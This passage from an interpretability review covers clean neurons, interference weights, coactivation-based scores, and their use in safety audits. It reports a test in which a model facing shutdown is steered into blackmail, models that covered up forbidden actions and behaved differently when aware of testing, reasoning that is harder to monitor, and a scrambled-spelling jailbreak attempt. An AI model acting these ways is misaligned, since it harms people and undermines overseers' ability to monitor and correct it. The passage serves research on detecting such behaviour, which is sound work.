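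*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) makes a more specific criticism, about scale. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

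They also found that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched an expert that the model uses for every token. When they included that expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of about 8%. But ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer reduced the necessary share to 12%.

The grammar circuit needs only 200 neurons, compared with 286,000 in the larger set, because it only has to preserve one choice between two verb forms. The larger set has to preserve the probability of every possible next token, over all kinds of text. A global description has to meet this second standard, and using clean neurons is not enough to make it short.

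The choice of test text matters too. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one motive for interpretability is anticipating unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description that distinguishes a neuron's usual texts from random ones may not predict what the neuron does there. The 95% accuracy is good evidence that the descriptions are informative, but random text is an easy comparison, and similar texts that don't activate the neuron would be a harder test.

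Groups at several organisations used different methods and reached similar conclusions, so the evidence that many neurons in modern language models have describable roles is fairly strong. There is weaker evidence that superposition never explained polysemantic neurons. It comes mainly from image models, and a network with readable neurons can still overlap many signals elsewhere.

### Clean neurons still share the residual stream

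In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. She thinks compression is needed much more in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. She also notes that VPD found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there are MLP neurons. Braun and colleagues' model has 12,288 MLP neurons but only about 10,000 subcomponents in use across all its matrices, including those for attention.

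If Linsefors is right, the neuron results hardly affect Anthropic's central finding, because the weight from "IN" to "utions" is on the direct path, which doesn't pass through any neurons. That path would have just as much interference even if every neuron in the MLP had exactly one function.

A monosemantic neuron can also have many interference weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. In Anthropic's small model, the 256 numbers in that vector determine the neuron's weights to all 4,096 logits. Suppose a neuron's only useful effect were to raise the score of "John". Its vector would still overlap somewhat with the unembedding vectors of unrelated tokens, so many of its weights would be interference that raised or lowered those tokens' scores.

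The neuron results matter more for the transcoder. If the one-layer model's 1,024 neurons were readable, Turner and colleagues could have used them directly instead of training 4,096 features. The rewritten model would then need no correction for the transcoder's errors, and it would have fewer virtual weights:

| Weights | With 4,096 features | With 1,024 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to MLP units | 20,971,520 | 5,242,880 |
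| Tokens to MLP units through attention | 83,886,080 | 20,971,520 |
| MLP units to logits | 16,777,216 | 4,194,304 |
| All other weights | 209,715,200 | 209,715,200 |
| Total | 331,350,016 | 240,123,904 |

This would remove about 27% of the weights before any pruning. The other three families would keep their 210 million weights, because they connect tokens and positions to each other or to logits without using the MLP.

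This model's neurons are probably not so clean. Cammarata notes that when Bricken and colleagues studied an earlier one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. He attributes such results partly to weak tools, and argues that modern models are easier to interpret. Someone could apply the newer methods to this model's neurons and repeat the pruning with those neurons as the units. If the neurons proved interpretable and the pruned model needed far fewer weights, the transcoder would be responsible for part of the density.

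Cammarata's account of neurons also suggests that some stray token weights may come from a coarse rule rather than an arbitrary overlap. A small network may give similar tokens similar vectors because it has learned one rule about all of them. For example, "utions" might get a high score from "IN" because its vector resembles those of tokens that do follow "IN". The weight would be harmful either way. A reader can delete it if the overlap is arbitrary, but if it comes from a coarse rule, a better basis would have a unit for what the tokens have in common and a correction for the exceptions.

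Training more copies of the model with different random seeds could help distinguish these explanations. Arbitrary overlaps should mostly change between copies, as they did in Olah's toy models. If "IN" consistently favoured "utions" or similar tokens, a shared rule would be more likely. In that case, grouping tokens by what they have in common might make the model sparser than pruning has.

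## Using the method on large models and in safety work

Turner and colleagues scored every connection in their one-layer model, but nobody could do the same for the most capable models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they suggest that their measures may still be useful in other models for weights that end at a logit, and they call for substitutes that take less compute for the other weights. Anthropic already had two such scores, which depend on how often features fire together, and its researchers have tried one of them in safety work.

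### Why the full method does not scale

The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. The largest transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*, built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features. A feature can affect only features in later layers, so about half of the $(3 \times 10^7)^2$ possible pairs have a virtual weight, or roughly $4.5 \times 10^{14}$. Storing these weights at two bytes each would take about 900 terabytes, excluding all paths through attention.

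Helpfulness is much harder to calculate because it requires a separate ablation for each weight. Testing every weight on a billion tokens, as in the one-layer study, would mean running the model on $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ tokens. At a billion tokens per second, this would take about 14 million years. Olah and colleagues also worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features. A hundred times as many features would have 10,000 times as many connections.

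The effectiveness formula needs a fixed list of each feature's effects on the logits. The one-layer model has such a list, so a program can score all the weights in one pass. A deep model doesn't, because most of a feature's influence passes through later layers and changes with the text.

However, few features are active at once. The Haiku transcoder averages 235 active features per token, which make about 27,000 pairs. Computing a score that depends only on how often features fire together therefore means counting those pairs at each token, rather than all $4.5 \times 10^{14}$.

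### Two scores based on coactivation

*Circuit Tracing* starts from the direct virtual weight $V_{ij}$ between a source feature $i$ and a target feature $j$. This is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of everything the source writes to the layers in between. Its two scores, expected residual attribution (ERA) and the target-weighted form (TWERA), are the expected and target-weighted attribution that Olah and colleagues later tested on toy models. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two activations, the scores are

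$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

TWERA gives more weight to strong activations of the target because weak ones are often polysemantic. Suppose a target has an activation of 10 on one token and 0.1 on each of nine others. ERA weights all ten tokens equally, while TWERA gives the strong one about 92% of the weight.

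Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ also stops TWERA from penalising rare targets. In the invented cases below, the source has an activation of 2 and the target 3 whenever they are active. In the last two rows, they are active only together:

| Case | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Together on one token in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Together on one token in a million | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 |

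Both scores remove the large weight between features that are never active together. TWERA also scores the rare connection the same as the common one, which helps researchers see what a source feature does when some of its targets are very specific.

*Circuit Tracing* demonstrates the improvement on a feature that prepares its 18-layer model to name a game. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking the connections by TWERA removes many of these and keeps sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

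The scores can also overemphasize coactivation. Suppose a source has an activation of 10 whenever its target is active, and the weight between them is only 0.02. That weight's TWERA is 0.2, the same as for a weight of 2 whose source has an activation of 10 for only 1% of the target's activity. The first pair might fire together only because both features respond to French, while the tiny weight contributes almost nothing. Anthropic's researchers found extremely small weights with high TWERA scores.

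Inhibition is a more serious problem for safety work. If a negative weight always keeps its target inactive, the two features never fire together, and both scores are zero. *Circuit Tracing* gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has "can't answer" features that make it decline to answer. Features for familiar people and facts suppress them, so the model answers questions about Michael Jordan but declines when asked about the invented "Michael Batkin". Researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive to explain why the model sometimes makes up an answer, and coactivation cannot show this.

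For the one-layer model, Turner and colleagues solved this problem by recalculating each feature's activation without the weight. For the Haiku transcoder, this would mean checking every active source against every later target, active or not. That is about 3.5 billion pairs per token, more than 100,000 times as many as coactivation requires. Anthropic's researchers instead found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. This approach works only if someone already suspects what to compare.

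Another way to avoid interference is to study a narrow subject. Anthropic's researchers ran 10,000 two-digit addition problems and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model this left 2,931 features, and most of the virtual weights between them made sense without rescoring. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into one that predicts a number ending in 5. But this selection requires a complete list of problems, which nobody could write for deception.

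### How many large weights go unused

The game feature is only one example, so Anthropic's researchers checked a larger sample from the 18-layer model. They took 1,000 features that were active on addition problems, spread evenly across the layers, and calculated all their incoming and outgoing virtual weights. They then looked for features that fired together anywhere in about 150 million tokens.

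Most of the small weights connected features that were never active together, but this alone is weak evidence of interference. The model's largest transcoder has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on each token, giving roughly 3,800 active pairs per token. Even if no pair repeated, 150 million tokens would cover only about 1% of the possible pairs, so most connections would go unused whether or not they were accidental.

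The large positive weights are more informative than the large negative ones, because a large positive weight should help to activate its target. Even among the largest one in a million, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together. Large negative weights also connected features that never fired together, but this would happen if they successfully inhibited their targets.

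Anthropic's researchers call the result suggestive because the sample may have missed the tokens where some weights matter. If two features fire together once in 100 million tokens on average, there is a 22% chance that they never fire together in a sample of 150 million. The sample also came from features involved in addition, which may not be typical of other features.

The one-layer model allows a direct comparison of expected attribution and effectiveness. Turner and colleagues plotted about 27,000 of its weights and describe the two measures as "quite similar". They caution against giving the switch to effectiveness much importance, and expect better units to help more than a better score.

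But this comparison is an easier test of expected attribution than one on a deep model would be. The tested version already included the recalculation that detects inhibition, so the agreement is little evidence of how the original ERA handles inhibitory weights. Expected attribution also assumes that a large effect inside the network reaches the output, and a one-layer model has no later features that could cancel it.

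### Predicting which feature will change an answer

A score for large models is useful if it helps researchers predict what a model will do. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested TWERA this way in May 2026. They began with two features that were active when a model answered "Green" to a question about the colour of grass. Both features fired on similar text about the colour green, and nearly all the tokens they promoted most were related to green. Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

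Their strongest connections, as measured by TWERA, explained the difference. The feature that mattered was linked to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other was linked to features for writing hex codes, the six-character colour codes used on web pages. This suggested that the second feature would matter if the question asked for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

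In the larger test, on ten groups of lookalikes, adding TWERA connections improved Claude Opus 4.7's ranking score from 0.457 to 0.381. Lower scores are better, and guessing averages 0.5. Also adding the tokens each feature promotes improved the score further, to 0.355.

A score of 0.355 means that the right feature's average rank in a group of four was about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Claude ranked each group several times, but there were only ten groups. Random guessing, with the same guess repeated each time for a given group, would score 0.355 or better about one time in ten. The hex-code result is more convincing because the connections led to a specific, correct prediction about a new question.

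Goel and colleagues also used the method in a safety audit. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to use the information. Several features were related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it instead of discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others did not.

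This shows that artificially strengthening the feature can cause blackmail, but not that the feature would be responsible if the model blackmailed someone without intervention. Still, it gives an auditor a good reason to monitor that feature first.

### Can safety researchers ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues think researchers studying alignment (whether a model has the aims its developers intended) can quite likely ignore interference weights. These weights don't lower the loss, so training doesn't select for them. If training produced a tendency to deceive, that tendency would presumably rely on connections that do lower the loss. Removing the interference weights would then make the tendency easier to find.

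They are not fully convinced, and say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They also suggest it may determine whether a global analysis of a network is possible. If researchers had to account for every accidental weight as well as the real ones, they would have far more to explain, and much of it would make no sense.

One difficulty is deciding which loss to use. For the one-layer model, helpfulness measures how much a weight helps the model predict ordinary text, because that was all the model learned to do. Companies train their assistants further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers or completed tasks. Suppose this training taught a model to hide its mistakes. The weights responsible might make its predictions of ordinary text slightly worse, and researchers who measured helpfulness on that text would then label them as interference. They would have to measure helpfulness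 on the tasks that shaped the behaviour instead.

The argument also doesn't cover attackers, who can exploit a connection whether or not training favoured it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show how in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using small networks trained to pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the evidence for all the classes into fewer dimensions than there were classes.

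In a simple case, a network represents four classes in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions. Its score for each class is the evidence for that class minus the evidence for the opposite class. Suppose the evidence for the four classes is 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0. The network correctly chooses class 1. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 to 0.2, class 1 still has the most evidence, but its score falls to 0.4. Class 2 still scores 0.5, so the network chooses it, even though the attacker changed only the evidence for class 3, which is still well below that for classes 1 and 2.

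Stevinson and colleagues derived the best small attack for such a network. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the evidence, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that read out the correct class and the attacker's chosen class, the best change to the input is

$$\delta \propto W_e^T\,(w_k - w_j)$$

In the example, this means lowering the evidence for classes 1 and 4 and raising it for classes 2 and 3, all by the same amount. The researchers then used a standard attack program to search for changes that fooled their trained networks. The changes it found closely matched the formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored about 0.

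Attacks on one network often worked on another if their features were arranged similarly, and the success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. In Olah's toy models, the interference differed between copies, which should make attacks hard to transfer. But features in those models were mostly independent, while Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data push networks towards particular arrangements. Real text contains many correlations, so some interference may be the same in many language models.

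Attacks on image classifiers also had the structure the theory predicts. In most of these experiments, the researchers inserted a narrow layer to force the classes to overlap, but they report that ordinary regularised training can create enough overlap on its own. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, though not necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also concludes that superposition is at least one cause of this vulnerability. It suggests that training a network to resist attacks is hard partly because the network would have to lose the extra capacity that superposition provides.

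None of this measures how much interference contributes to attacks on language models. Tokens are crowded in these models. Llama 3 8B, for example, represents more than 128,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. But an attacker who can only type text can't adjust the input by tiny amounts, and has to find a sequence of tokens that produces the necessary combination of features.

Effectiveness and helpfulness would probably not reflect such a combination, because both are averages over ordinary text and give little weight to rare events. A pruned model could behave normally on ordinary text but lack a connection that an attacker had found, so an auditor who studied only the pruned model would miss the danger.

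Researchers could calculate the scores on transcripts of attacks, or record each weight's largest effect as well as its average. But the features may not work well on such text. *Circuit Tracing* includes a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, but nearly all the activity on the scrambled words was transcoder error, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal.

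For now, it seems reasonable to ignore interference when studying what a model has learned to do, as long as the text includes the situations of concern. But it would be unsafe to rely on a pruned description to show that a model can resist attack.

### Why two leading teams changed their priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile turned to more immediate problems, for several reasons that Lindsey gives in his update of 3 December 2026. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is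 harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change on 1 December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that nearly complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, but partial understanding has already proved useful. Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the model was often aware that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the direction in its activations that represented this awareness, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

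The DeepMind team also regrets how it measured progress. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced a network's activations for a given number of active features, without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful. Nanda and colleagues learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team now recommends choosing tasks where success would show progress towards making advanced AI safe.

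The same criticism applies to the pruning results for the one-layer model, because nobody knows what density would make the model understandable or how much the loss would rise at that density. The steering test comes closer to what the DeepMind team recommends, since each question has a right answer that an auditor would want to know.

Nanda and colleagues do not say that others should abandon the older programme. One commenter on their post argued that choosing research by its expected usefulness discourages important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that researchers must now compete with simpler methods that don't look inside the model, so the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether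 or not they help anyone understand the network.

Cammarata is more optimistic about the older programme because he thinks neurons are mostly readable already, and because researchers can now use AI agents to run experiments "at agentic scale". This could weaken the objection that the one-layer model's eight million weights would take a person years to read, since many agents working at once could describe them much sooner. People would still need a way to check the descriptions and combine them into an account they could follow.

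The older programme's main advantage for safety is that it could reveal a behaviour before anyone finds a prompt that triggers it. Shone and Dunlap have made some progress towards this by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used the differences to help an auditor find behaviours that the finetuning had hidden, and some of their methods need only the weights. Comparing two versions of one model may also avoid much of the interference problem, because accidental weights that finetuning leaves unchanged don't show up as differences.
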